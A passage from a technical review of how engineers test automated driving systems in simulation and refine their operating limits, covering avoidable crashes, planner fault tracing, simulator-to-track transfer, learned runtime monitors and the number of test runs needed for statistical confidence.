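The program first makes 100 attempts to find better values for three of the planner's parameters, which affect how strongly it brakes and how wide an area it monitors. If none prevents the crash, a separate safety policy takes over the car for the last two seconds. At each step, the policy samples 30 combinations of acceleration and steering and picks the one with the lowest estimated risk of a later crash. Braking hard would be simpler, but it could cause a rear-end collision. Because the policy can steer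 and the planner controls only speed, the policy can avoid some crashes that the planner could not.

Nishiyama and colleagues trained the other cars by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They used 50 driving policies at a time, chosen to be either similar or as varied as possible. Each row of the table covers 15,000 runs.

| Scene | Other drivers | Failures | Avoided with new parameters | Avoided only by the safety policy | Not avoided |
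|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning car | similar | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Turning car | varied | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Crossing car | similar | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Crossing car | varied | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

With varied drivers, 95 of the 388 failures (24 per cent) remained. In one group of these, the third car had left its course and driven straight at the vehicle. Some of the 95 may still have been avoidable, because a hundred attempts cannot cover every parameter setting and the safety policy had learned its risk estimates from a car that acted at random.

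In one avoidable crash, the car in front stopped suddenly while turning a corner, and the planner began to brake. The stopped car then fell outside the narrow area that the planner was monitoring, so the planner accelerated again and hit it. Monitoring a wider area should have prevented this crash, but it could also change how the planner behaves in other situations.

If no planner could have avoided a crash, the planner is not at fault, but the operating limit still may be. Suppose the invented parking car from the first section is travelling at 2.5 m/s when a pedestrian steps out 0.30 metres ahead. Even if the car brakes immediately at 7 m/s², it needs 0.45 metres to stop. From 2.0 m/s it would need only 0.29 metres, so a lower speed limit could prevent a crash that a faster reaction could not. No speed limit protects the vehicle from a car that drives straight at it, so engineers can leave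 such failures out of the refinement. Researchers in 2026 also used counterfactual reruns to rewrite a rule, but they changed the inputs instead of the planner.

### Searching only for crashes that the car could avoid

Sorting failures after the search wastes the runs that produced unavoidable ones. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead checks whether failures are avoidable during the search. It uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that controls the vehicle threatening the car under test. The policy is trained to create situations where a crash is physically avoidable but the tested system still crashes.

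To judge what is solvable, Ruan and colleagues start from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of safe-distance rules developed by the driver-assistance company Mobileye. These rules allow for a reaction time and assume cautious braking. Ruan and colleagues remove both, because a quick driver could survive many encounters that the rules class as unsafe. For a stationary obstacle, this leaves only the braking term of the stopping formula from the first section, v²/(2a). If the obstacle is a vehicle moving in the same direction, the formula subtracts that vehicle's stopping distance, and a second condition ensures that the gap never closes while both are braking.

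By this formula, the invented parking car needs 0.45 metres at 2.5 m/s, or 0.95 metres with its detection delay included. If a pedestrian steps out at a distance between these two, a collision is avoidable in principle, but not by this system. Ruan and colleagues call this region the "boundary band".

Their full score also gives credit for steering, based on how far the car could move sideways before impact. The program calculates the score for every frame of the simulation. A negative score means no combination of braking and steering would prevent the crash. The score is an estimate because it assumes the closing speed stays constant for the short time until impact.

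A small neural network learns during the search to predict how close the tested system is to a collision. The training uses the solvability score of each frame, because an average over a whole run could mask a few impossible frames among many harmless ones. If the score is below a threshold, or about to fall below it, the program adjusts the policy to make the situation solvable again. Otherwise it adjusts the policy to increase the predicted risk.

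Ruan and colleagues tested ScenePilot in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on eight traffic situations with ten routes each. Three driving controllers crashed in an average of 89.3 per cent of the runs it generated, compared with 83.1 per cent for ChatScene, the strongest of seven earlier generators. ScenePilot also produced a smaller share of physically impossible frames than ChatScene, excluding the final 0.8 seconds before impact. It performed well only when it used both of its measures. In the right-turn situation, the collision rate was 12 per cent with the risk prediction alone, 74 per cent with the solvability score alone and 91 per cent with both.

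We can learn little about a complete driving system from these collision rates, because the three controllers receive only four numbers: the distance to the next waypoint, the car's speed, its rate of turn, and whether a vehicle is in front. More capable systems crashed less often. In 100 left-turn scenarios generated against CARLA's autopilot, the autopilot crashed in 11 per cent and TransFuser, which drives from raw sensor data, crashed in 16 per cent. A rule-based agent still crashed in 77 per cent.

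Retraining provides better evidence that the failures were avoidable. Ruan and colleagues trained one controller further on ScenePilot's scenarios from eight of the ten routes and tested it on the other two. Its collision rate fell from 85.4 to 7.2 per cent, so a different policy could get the same car through most of the tests. Training on ChatScene's scenarios reduced the rate to 13.4 per cent, but worked better in the two situations with an obstacle in the road, where the controller trained on ScenePilot's scenarios still crashed in 20 and 17.5 per cent of tests.

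### Tracing a failure to the planner

Even an avoidable crash may not be the planner's fault. To find the cause, engineers need a trace that records what the detector reported, how much braking the planner requested and how the car actually moved. They can first calculate whether the car had room to stop when the detector reported the obstacle. If there wasn't enough room, the detection came too late for that speed. If there was, they compare the requested braking with the car's motion. A request for too little braking points to the planner, while a strong request that the car did not follow points to the controller or the brakes.

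*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Apollo, an open-source driving system by the Chinese company Baidu, hit a stationary vehicle that its perception software had not detected reliably from far away. Despite the late detection, the car could still have stopped in time, because detection became reliable at about 20 metres and the car needed only about 6.5 metres to stop at its maximum deceleration of 6 m/s². These figures imply a speed of about 8.8 m/s, from which steady braking at 2 m/s² would have been enough. The planner did not brake hard enough because the software that smooths its path for passenger comfort prevented full braking.

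Kim and colleagues designed SafePlanner to find such faults. Apollo's planner classifies each situation as one of 14 "scenes", such as following a lane or stopping at a stop sign, and the scene determines which manoeuvres it considers. Kim and colleagues extracted 80 possible transitions between scenes from the planner's code, and could test 30 of them with their simulator's maps and Apollo's existing settings. They combined these with 32 behaviours of one other vehicle, such as cutting in while braking, to create 712 starting scenarios. An evolutionary search then varied the other vehicle's position, movement and speed.

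A test failed if the car collided, stood still for too long or did not complete its journey or emergency manoeuvre. Of 20,635 tests, 520 failed. Kim and colleagues used Apollo's internal messages and the simulator's data to sort these by hand into 156 groups and then into 15 root causes, 14 of them previously unknown. At most 113 of the 520 failures were collisions. A requirement that covers only collisions, like the one for the parking system, would have missed the others.

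Many of these faults have no natural connection to an operating limit. In one, Apollo did not change lanes because it measured 3.88 metres between the lane centres and its settings allowed at most 3.80. In another, the car stopped at a stop sign with its front just over the line and recalculated its route. Apollo then classified the situation as ordinary lane following, in which it never removes the virtual wall it places at a stop sign, so the car stayed there permanently. The obvious remedy is to correct the condition in the code, although engineers could instead exclude stop signs from the ODD.

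Replacing a component gives stronger evidence about the cause of a failure than reading its messages. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a model car around an indoor track with two obstacles. The car left the track or hit an obstacle in four of eight runs. When they bypassed its perception and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, the car completed all eight runs, so the failures had come from perception.

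### The same tests in two simulators

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg and colleagues studied how far a failure depends on the simulator. They tested a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators, Pro-SiVIC and PreScan, the latter of which the emergency-braking study had also used. The system warns the driver but does not brake. They counted a violation when the car hit or nearly hit a pedestrian the system had not detected. They used an evolutionary search to generate 400 scenarios in each simulator, then ran each set in the other.

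Of the 229 violations found in PreScan, only 78 (34 per cent) were also violations in Pro-SiVIC. In 45 of the others, the system detected the pedestrian in Pro-SiVIC, and in the remaining 106 the car and the pedestrian did not come close enough for a violation. When the violations found in Pro-SiVIC were rerun in PreScan, 212 of 236 (90 per cent) remained. A team that only checked Pro-SiVIC's violations in PreScan would have concluded that the simulators largely agree.

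They kept the scene simple, with a straight road and no buildings beside it. They suggest the differences may come from how the simulators model sensors or pedestrians' movements.

The two simulators' results would have led to different operating limits. Borg and colleagues fitted a decision tree to the results from each simulator. In PreScan, 181 of the 229 violations occurred when the car drove faster than 68 km/h, which suggests a speed limit. In Pro-SiVIC, the tree described most violations by the pedestrian's direction and walking speed, which a car cannot know in advance. The only conclusion that the trees and test results supported for both simulators was that the system was likely to fail at 72 km/h or more.

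Borg and colleagues recommend using several simulators and choosing measures that depend little on a simulator's sensor models. When they reran the Pro-SiVIC scenarios in PreScan, the smallest distance between the pedestrian and the system's warning area changed by no more than 1 metre in 87 per cent of cases. The smallest time-to-collision, which came from the simulated sensor, changed by more than 3.5 seconds in almost half of them. Labels computed from positions are therefore a safer basis for a limit than labels computed from simulated sensor output.

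### From the simulator to the track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared simulated results with those from a real car. They built a virtual copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and ran an earlier version of Apollo both in the simulator and in a Lincoln saloon. The car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian.

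Fremont and colleagues ran 1,294 simulations, of which 2 per cent were unsafe. They then tested seven of the simulated conditions on a track, where a pulley pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Two of these had been unsafe in simulation, three had been safe but close to unsafe ones, and two had been clearly safe. The conditions that were unsafe in simulation led to unsafe behaviour in five of eight track runs, including one collision. Those that were safe in simulation were also safe in 14 of 15 track runs. In the other run, the smallest distance was 5.85 metres in the simulator and 1.94 metres on the track.

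The result supports using simulation to choose track tests, but eight runs are too few to show how often simulated failures transfer to the track. Even if the runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for five out of eight would extend from about 24 to 91 per cent. The track runs also did not reproduce the simulated conditions exactly, partly because somebody had to start the dummy by hand. In five track runs of one condition, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Repeated simulations of the same test also varied, but less.

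Fremont and colleagues also replayed recordings of the six unsafe track runs to look for causes. They attributed four to the planner, which switched between yielding to the pedestrian and trying to pass first. In another run, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The only collision resulted from a perception failure, in which Apollo did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second.

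Track tests are too expensive for mapping a whole boundary. Eight people needed half a day to set up this one scenario and another half a day for about 25 runs. A model car is cheaper, and Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco used one to compare real driving with pure simulation and with "mixed reality", in which the model car physically drives while a program inserts virtual objects into its sensor data. They tested a modular system, with separate perception and planning, and a neural network that steers directly from camera images. The table gives the number of failed runs.

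| System and track | Real driving | Simulation | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, same track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Neural network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulator raised five false alarms in the first row, which could lead to a needless exclusion, and missed failures in the second and third rows, which could lead to false acceptances. Mixed reality gave the right number of failures in every row, but the runs were few and used a model car and stationary obstacles.

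The simulator was much more accurate for the planner alone. When the modular system's planner received the true obstacle positions, it passed every run in both settings, and the difference between its real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, similarly thought that a simulator can be good enough for testing planning but unsuitable for testing perception. A limit on speed near parked cars may therefore transfer better from simulation than a limit on fog.

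Direct evidence on this point is still scarce. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulation and reality. Only 61 of them reported more than one kind of measure, such as the realism of sensor data together with safety outcomes. Even these do not establish which differences cause a test to pass in the simulator and fail on the road.

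### Repairing the planner or narrowing the limit

If a failure was avoidable, came from the planner and is likely to happen on the road, engineers can repair the planner or forbid the conditions in which it fails. The choice depends partly on the fault. Kim and colleagues patched four of Apollo's 15 faults, and each of the four involved wrong settings or faulty conditions in the code. The failures disappeared, and the team saw no side effects. They did not patch the faults in path optimisation because a change there could cause new failures in situations that Apollo had handled well. For faults like these, a narrower operating limit may be safer until somebody solves that problem.

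Failures can help repair a planner that learned from examples. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*, present GenBo, a tool that does this for a neural network that keeps a simulated car in its lane. GenBo leaves the track unchanged and varies the car's starting position, direction and speed. It looks for boundary pairs, as Mullins did, but each pair consists of two starting states on the same track. In one pair, the car stayed in its lane when it started at about 24 km/h but left it when it started from the same place at about 27 km/h.

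To find a pair, GenBo starts with two similar states from which the car succeeds. It creates a sequence of harder versions by moving the car away from the lane centre, turning it further from the road's direction or increasing its speed, then simulates the hardest version first. If the car fails from both states, GenBo tries a version from the middle of the sequence and continues halving until the car succeeds from one state and fails from the other. For the most fully trained network, GenBo found an average of about six pairs per search on a track that the network normally completed without error.

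GenBo then places an autopilot in each failing state. The autopilot has access to the exact layout of the track, so it can often recover where the network could not. If it keeps the car in the lane for five seconds, GenBo stores the camera images and the autopilot's steering angles as new training examples. GenBo discards the other cases, so this step is a further test of whether each failure was avoidable. Biagiola and Tonella then retrained the network from scratch on the old and new examples.

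They repaired two versions of the network this way, one from earlier and one from later in the same training process. The table shows how often each version completed a 30-second drive on eight tracks not used in training. Curvature is the inverse of the radius of the tightest bend, so a higher number means a sharper bend.

| Curvature | Earlier version, before → after | Later version, before → after |
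|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 21% → 87% | 70% → 93% |
| 0.28 | 33% → 81% | 23% → 78% |
| 0.29 | 16% → 75% | 0% → 0% |
| 0.31 | 0% → 20% | 1% → 16% |
| 0.32 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 0.33 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 0.34 | 0% → 0% | 56% → 72% |
| 0.39 | 0% → 0.2% | 0% → 1% |

Retraining raised the average success rate from 9 to 33 per cent for the earlier version and from 19 to 33 per cent for the later one. Both versions still failed about two thirds of the time, so both needed an operating limit.

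A limit on curvature looks promising for the earlier version. After the repair, that version succeeded in at least 75 per cent of drives on the three tracks with a curvature of up to 0.29 and in at most 20 per cent on the rest. Even the higher success rates are far from safe, but the dividing line is clear. The same limit would not suit the later version, which comes from a later stage of the same training process. It would allow the track with a curvature of 0.29, a mirror image of the training track, where the later version failed every time. It would also forbid the track with a curvature of 0.34, where the later version succeeded in 72 per cent of drives.

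## Learning limits from traces and checking them on new runs, 2020 to 2022

The curvature limit for GenBo's repaired network was drawn from eight tracks and may not hold on others. The critical regions of NSGAII-DT have the same weakness, because they describe past runs. From 2020, researchers learned conditions under which a system should be safe and checked them against behaviour not used in the learning. Some tried to prove the conditions mathematically, which works only for small components. Others ran new simulations, which work for any system that a simulator can run but always leave some uncertainty.

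### Mining a condition and proving it

In *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions*, Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues (2021) describe EPIcuRus, a tool for control software in aircraft, satellites and similar machines. Engineers give it a requirement and a component written in Simulink, a graphical language for modelling control systems. The tool looks for an "environment assumption", a condition on the component's inputs under which the requirement holds. If the inputs describe driving conditions, this condition serves as an operating limit.

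EPIcuRus relies on a model checker, a program that tries to prove a property for all possible inputs instead of testing some of them. The model checker, QVtrace, first tries to prove that the component always meets the requirement or always violates it. In either case there is no condition to learn. Otherwise the tool repeats three steps:

1. It simulates the component with several hundred inputs and labels each test as a pass or a fail.
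2. A learning algorithm proposes a condition that allows the passing tests and forbids the failing ones.
3. QVtrace tries to prove that the component meets the requirement for every input that the condition allows. The tool can stop at the first proof or use the remaining time to look for a broader condition.

The tests come first because they are cheap. For one satellite component, a simulation took 0.9 seconds and a model check about 21 seconds.

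The first version of EPIcuRus, from 2020, learned conditions with decision trees, so each part of a condition compared a single input with a constant. The 2021 version uses genetic programming, which evolves formulas much as NSGA-II evolves scenarios, by mixing parts of two formulas and randomly replacing others. These formulas can add, subtract, multiply and divide inputs, so in principle they could express the invented parking car's curved boundary exactly, as 0.2v + v²/14 < distance, whereas a decision tree can only approximate it with steps.

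The search scores each formula on the tests that the formula allows. If some failed, the score is the share that passed. If all passed, the score is 1 plus the share of all tests that the formula allows. With 300 tests, a formula that allows 60, all of which passed, scores 1 + 60/300 = 1.2. Another formula that allows 150, of which 147 passed, scores 147/150 = 0.98. The stricter formula ranks higher because allowing even one failed test puts a formula below any that allows only passed tests, however many passed tests the stricter one excludes.

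A perfect score covers only the tested inputs, so the proof still matters. For a controller that regulates the flow through two tanks, one run produced the condition that an input should be at most 0.5855 or at least 2.0065. QVtrace could not prove this condition, although the same condition with thresholds of 0.58 and 2 is correct. Any false acceptances must therefore lie between 0.58 and 0.5855, a range that a few hundred tests could easily miss.

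Gaaloul and colleagues compared genetic programming with decision trees and with random formulas on 19 requirements. They varied how the inputs changed over time, which gave 32 problems, and ran each method 100 times on each problem for up to an hour.

| Method | Problems solved in at least one run | Runs that ended with a proven condition | Average share of inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic programming | 31 of 32 | 47.9% | about 50% |
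| Decision trees | 26 of 32 | 46.7% | about 30% |
| Random formulas | 22 of 32 | 48.9% | about 42% |

Genetic programming was no more likely than the other methods to find a provable condition in a single run, but it solved more of the problems and its conditions excluded less. The averages in the last column cover partly different problems, because they include only each method's successful runs.

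### What the proof step can handle

The 19 requirements remained from an initial set of 94. QVtrace could not process the models behind 16 of the others, and another 11 were too complex for it to reach a verdict. It proved 47 for all inputs and refuted one, so these 48 needed no condition. Some of QVtrace's proofs cover only a limited number of time steps. EPIcuRus accepts them, although a violation could still occur after those steps.

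The hardest case was a component of ESAIL, a small satellite for maritime services. QVtrace could not load the satellite's full control model, which has 2,817 blocks, but it could load the part that controls the satellite's orientation once 19 of that part's blocks had been replaced by hand. For one requirement, Gaaloul and colleagues worked with the satellite's engineers to work out the correct condition, which had ten terms. The two terms with the largest effect each appeared in 59 to 88 of 100 genetic programming runs, depending on which half of the condition they belonged to. QVtrace could not prove any of the formulas from these runs. When the researchers restricted the search to simpler formulas, it proved 16 out of 100, and each took about six hours of computing. The engineers still found the simpler conditions useful, although these conditions ruled out many inputs that the component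 could handle.

This kind of proof is far from possible for a complete driving system. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) applies formal verification to a much simpler case, a neural network that steers a car in CARLA on a highway and on a main city road. The network is small and was trained to imitate a larger one, because larger networks take more computation to verify. Each proof covers a single moment, and only the camera images on a gradual transition between two rendered ones. To check a planner that reacts to pedestrians over several seconds, engineers have to use new runs instead.

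### What a monitor may observe

Researchers at Berkeley and their colleagues took this second route. They wanted a runtime monitor that would warn, during driving, that the system was about to leave the conditions in which it is safe. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, explain how to turn simulation traces into examples from which a program can learn such a monitor. They use TaxiNet, an experimental neural network from Boeing that estimates from camera images how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway centreline. The monitor should hand over control, for instance to a pilot, before the aircraft strays too far.

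The simulator records things that no sensor on the vehicle could measure, so Torfah and colleagues remove from each trace whatever the vehicle cannot observe reliably. They suggest that TaxiNet's monitor should use the weather and the time of day, and perhaps avoid the camera images and the network's own output, because both may be unreliable in the situations the monitor should detect. The monitor can also use quantities calculated from several measurements, such as the change in the aircraft's heading.

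They then cut each trace into short windows of equal length. An aircraft recovers quickly from a small patch of skid marks but may leave the runway after a long one, so the monitor needs the last few seconds, not the whole journey. They label a window unsafe if the system violates the requirement within a set number of steps after it ends, called the prediction horizon. The horizon should be long enough for the fallback to work. The invented parking car needs 0.2 seconds to detect a pedestrian and 0.36 seconds to brake from 2.5 m/s, so at ten steps a second its horizon should be at least six steps.

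In the parking trace, the first row with contact is at 3.4 seconds. With a horizon of six steps, every window that ends between 2.8 and 3.3 seconds is unsafe. But at 2.8 seconds the pedestrian may still be hidden behind the van. The sensors then record the same data as in a run without a pedestrian, where the window is safe. Torfah and colleagues recommend resolving such contradictions before the learning starts, because some learning algorithms behave unpredictably on contradictory data. How engineers resolve the contradictions affects the limit. If they always keep the unsafe label, the monitor will raise an alarm whenever the car passes a parked van at 2.5 m/s. The monitor will probably miss the hidden pedestrian if they keep the more common label instead.

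### Learning from the monitor's mistakes

In 2022, members of the same group presented a framework that defines an ODD in terms of such windows, learns a monitor for the ODD and repeatedly corrects the monitor. The bachelor's thesis *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025) restates the definitions and applies a variation of the framework to driving.

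In this framework, an ODD is defined in terms of the observations that the monitor receives, the rule that extracts them from the full trace, and the prediction horizon d. A sequence of observations belongs to the ODD if the system stays safe for the next d steps in every situation that could have produced it. SAE's definition concerns the conditions that the system was designed for, whereas here the ODD depends on how the system behaves. Repairing the planner can therefore change the ODD even if nobody edits the specification.

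The definition is also strict. If even one in a thousand possible continuations ends in a collision, the sequence lies outside the ODD and a perfect monitor would raise an alarm. Driving past the van at 2.5 m/s would therefore be outside the parking car's ODD. Cluitmans notes that engineers might in practice accept such a small risk to avoid constant interruptions.

No monitor will match the definition perfectly, because learning it exactly would require every possible trace. The framework therefore improves the monitor in a loop:

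1. Engineers simulate the system, cut the traces into windows and label them.
2. A learning algorithm fits a classifier, such as a decision tree, to the windows.
3. In new runs, they compare the monitor's verdicts with what actually happens. This comparison is the conformance test.
4. If the monitor meets a quality level that the engineers set in advance, they stop. Otherwise they add the windows that it misjudged to the training data, with the correct labels, and return to step 2.

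The misjudged windows are called counterexamples, and the procedure is called counterexample-guided refinement. A missed alarm is like a false acceptance, because the car keeps driving in a situation it cannot handle. A false alarm is like a needless exclusion. The procedure corrects both, but engineers should give missed alarms more weight.

False alarms are difficult to count when the monitor controls the brakes. If it stops the car and no collision follows, the trace does not show whether one would have happened otherwise. Cluitmans could not simply repeat the run without the monitor, because the simulation draws random numbers as the car drives. A car that stops early uses fewer of them, so all the later runs in the series turn out differently. Cluitmans instead measured the share of runs with an alarm and the share with a collision, both of which a good monitor should keep low.

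### Three driving scenarios

Cluitmans tested the loop with a moving car and a parked one in a simple simulator. The monitor received the distances from the two front corners of the moving car to the parked car, the rates at which these distances changed, and the steering angle. It used five steps of data at a time to predict whether a collision would happen ten steps (one second) later. When it raised an alarm, the car braked. Cluitmans ran 50 rounds per scenario, each with 2,000 new runs, and refitted the decision tree from scratch each round to all the data collected so far.

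The first scenario checked whether the method worked at all. The cars collided if and only if they were in the same lane, and the monitor had data on whether they were. The tree needed only one split, and no collisions occurred in any round.

In the second scenario, Cluitmans placed the cars at random on the centrelines of their lanes and no longer told the monitor whether their lanes matched. The share of runs with an alarm stayed fairly stable, but the share with a collision fell suddenly to almost zero after about 20 rounds, around the time the tree grew by about 70 nodes. In every remaining collision, the alarm came too late or not at all. Braking worked whenever the monitor gave enough warning, so the remaining collisions were due to errors in its predictions.

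In the third scenario, the car pulled out from a parking place behind the parked car, so it steered much more. Collisions were again rare, but in some of the later rounds the monitor raised an alarm in almost every run. The early monitors were arguably better, because both collisions and alarms were rare with them. A team that tracked only collisions would have missed this decline, which Cluitmans attributes to overfitting. More rounds of counterexamples therefore do not necessarily improve a monitor.

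The trees also became hard to read. The final tree in the second scenario had 213 nodes, too many to print in the thesis. Engineers can still use such a tree as a monitor but could hardly write it into a specification as an operating limit.

### Later monitors, 2022 to 2026

A single monitor may perform poorly because of the particular runs used to train it, so in 2023 the Berkeley group combined several. According to Cluitmans, the group trained a set of decision trees and either took a majority vote or used a method that picks the least risky option. If each of three monitors is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, independently of the others, the majority is wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 per cent of cases. With five monitors, it is wrong in 0.9 per cent. But monitors trained on the same simulator and sensors tend to make the same mistakes, and voting will not help if none of them can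 detect what is behind the van.

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) instead adds a safety margin to the prediction, based on the prediction errors in held-out runs. With 99 such runs, engineers can take the 95th smallest error as the margin. In a new run from the same conditions, the probability that the error exceeds this margin is at most 5 per cent. The paper tests the method on two neural networks that keep a car in its lane round a long bend in CARLA. Because CARLA runs in real time, collecting data was slow, and the paper evaluates only one version of the algorithm there. In 2026, researchers used similar calibration to adjust a boundary directly.

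The most recent successor, *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026), replaces the classifier with a model of the system. The method represents the system as a set of states and learns the probability of moving from each state to the next. It records each probability as an interval that narrows as runs accumulate. Suppose an interval starts at 0.1 to 0.9 and this starting guess counts as ten observations. If the simulation then visits the state ten times and makes the transition three times, the lower end becomes (10 × 0.1 + 3)/20 = 0.20 and the upper end (10 × 0.9 + 3)/20 = 0.60. After 90 visits and 27 transitions in total, the interval would be 0.28 to 0.36.

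The monitor calculates the highest risk of a violation that the intervals allow, so it is more cautious where data are scarce. To decide when to stop collecting runs, Skurka and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest possible risk for each of a set of sampled traces. They stop if the average difference is below a chosen threshold, and otherwise collect more runs near the traces with the widest range. In one benchmark with two robots, an ordinary model without intervals underestimated the risk for almost half of the traces, while the interval model almost never did.

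Collecting runs where the model was uncertain saved effort in some benchmarks and made little difference in others. The largest benchmark did not finish within 12 hours, and on the second largest every method gave estimates far from the correct risk. None of the benchmarks involved cars on a road. The stopping rule also depends on having the right list of states. In some tests, the researchers withheld some variables, which removes the method's mathematical guarantee. In one, a version of the board game Snakes and Ladders, the monitor underestimated the risk for some traces. A model with enough data to give narrow intervals can still leave out something that matters, so the finished monitor needs a test on new runs.

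### How many runs a test needs

The size of that test depends on what the engineers want to show. Suppose they have revised an operating limit and want to show that the system fails in less than 1 per cent of runs inside it. They draw conditions at random from inside the new limit, in proportion to how often they expect them on the road, and simulate them. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance that n independent runs would all pass would be

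0.99ⁿ

A system that fails in 1 per cent of runs has a just over 5 per cent chance of passing 298 independent runs in a row, and a just under 5 per cent chance of passing 299. If all 299 runs pass, the engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. At 1.2 minutes a run, the average for the emergency-braking study of 2018, the test would take one simulator about six hours.

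Even a good limit can easily fail the test. If the true failure rate is 0.5 per cent, half the permitted rate, the chance that all 299 runs pass is only 22 per cent. At a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance is 74 per cent. Engineers who expect an occasional failure can plan a test that allows one. This takes 473 runs, or about nine and a half hours, and they must choose it before seeing any results.

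Estimating the failure rate takes far more runs than showing that it lies below a given value. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that works whatever the true rate is. In its one-sided form, it states that the chance of the true rate exceeding the observed share by ε or more is at most

exp(−2nε²)

With ε = 0.01 and a 5 per cent chance of error, n has to be at least ln(20)/(2 × 0.01²), or 14,979 runs, which would take one simulator about 300 hours. If 150 of them failed, about 1 per cent, the engineers could be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 2 per cent. The number of runs is so large partly because the inequality also has to hold for failure rates near 50 per cent, where results vary most. Exact calculations need fewer runs when failures are rare.

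Each sample has to be a separate run. A ten-second run at ten steps a second contains almost a hundred overlapping windows, but they all describe the same encounter. Three such runs provide nearly 300 windows, but these are much weaker evidence than 299 independent results.

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 per cent may not be enough. If each run simulates a pedestrian stepping out in front of the car, there could still be a collision in nearly one of every hundred such encounters. To show a rate below one in 10,000 with the same confidence, engineers need 29,956 runs without a failure, which would take one simulator 25 days.

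### Why the test needs fresh runs

Runs from a directed search are a poor substitute for new runs, even though reusing them would save time. The search favours dangerous conditions, so its share of failures does not estimate the rate on the road. Its runs are also not independent, because the results of earlier runs determine the later ones. Even a search that finds no failures does not show that the rate is low, since it may have covered the wrong region. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *ScenicProver* that searching for failures can show that a system violates its requirement, but gives no probability that the system will behave safely in a given environment.

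A search is still useful before the random test because it will usually find a failure sooner than random sampling would, and a single genuine failure inside the new limit shows that the limit allows an unsafe condition. Engineers can revise the limit until the search finds no more failures, and then draw the random sample.

Engineers need new test runs each time they revise a limit. Suppose three of 299 test runs fail, all at more than 2.4 m/s beside parked vans, and the engineers forbid that combination. None of the remaining runs fail, but that would be the case whatever the true failure rate inside the new limit, because the engineers chose the limit to exclude the three failures. The old test runs are now part of the training data, which the engineers can still use to set the next limit.

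Even when every test uses fresh runs, testing more limits raises the chance that one passes by luck. A limit with a failure rate of exactly 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test of 299 runs. If engineers test ten such limits, each on 299 fresh runs, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. To keep the overall chance at 5 per cent, they can plan for ten rounds and require 99.5 per cent confidence in each, which takes 528 runs, or about ten and a half hours, per round. The same problem arises when a team trains 50 monitors and keeps the one with the best results, because that monitor may have been lucky and the team cannot tell from its test runs.

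Repairing the planner takes more work still, because the whole system then needs testing again. Vin and colleagues' tool reduces this work by treating components separately, so engineers retest only those that have changed. It can also replace some of the tests with proofs. In their example, an emergency brake measures the distance to the car in front with a radar, a laser sensor and a camera, and uses the middle of the three values. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, two of the three values are accurate, so the middle one must be accurate too. Engineers can prove this case and use their simulations for the other conditions.

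Suppose proofs covered 60 per cent of all encounters. To show an overall failure rate below 1 per cent, the engineers would only need to show that the rate in the other 40 per cent was below 2.5 per cent. That takes 119 runs without a failure instead of 299, or less than two and a half hours. This smaller number of runs is enough only if the manufacturers' guarantees hold. If the radar is less accurate than promised, the proof no longer applies, and nobody has tested those conditions.

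## Refining the limits of a valet parking system with decision trees, 2024 and 2025

Few papers print a revised limit in enough detail for a reader to check it on fresh runs. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance do so for the valet parking system from the FOCETA project. They derive the first limits from a hazard analysis, revise them with decision trees fitted to simulation traces, and use the result in a program that estimates, while the car is driving, how far to trust its object detector. They describe the revision in only a short passage and an example with seven rules. Some of these rules contradict each other and others go against common sense, so the example also shows what can go wrong.

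### From the car's abilities to a table of ranges

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance begin with an ability graph, a diagram of what the car must be able to do. Arrows lead from each ability to the simpler ones it relies on, and each arrow has quality requirements such as timing or sensing precision. The bottom of the graph shows the outside conditions that affect an ability. For example, "detect obstacle" depends on the weather, sun angle, illumination and car park layout. The graph names categories of conditions but gives no numerical values.

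A hazard analysis then turns the categories into attributes that somebody can measure. The hazard is that the system fails to detect an object adequately. For the events that lead to the hazard and those that follow from it, the analysis lists the conditions that matter:

| Event | Conditions |
|---|---|
| An object is present | open or closed car park, drivers, pedestrians |
| The system detects it | rain, fog, snow, lighting, sun angle, car speed, bends and slopes |
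| The car brakes | wet, snowy or sandy surface, car speed |
| The car collides | drivers, pedestrians, car speed |

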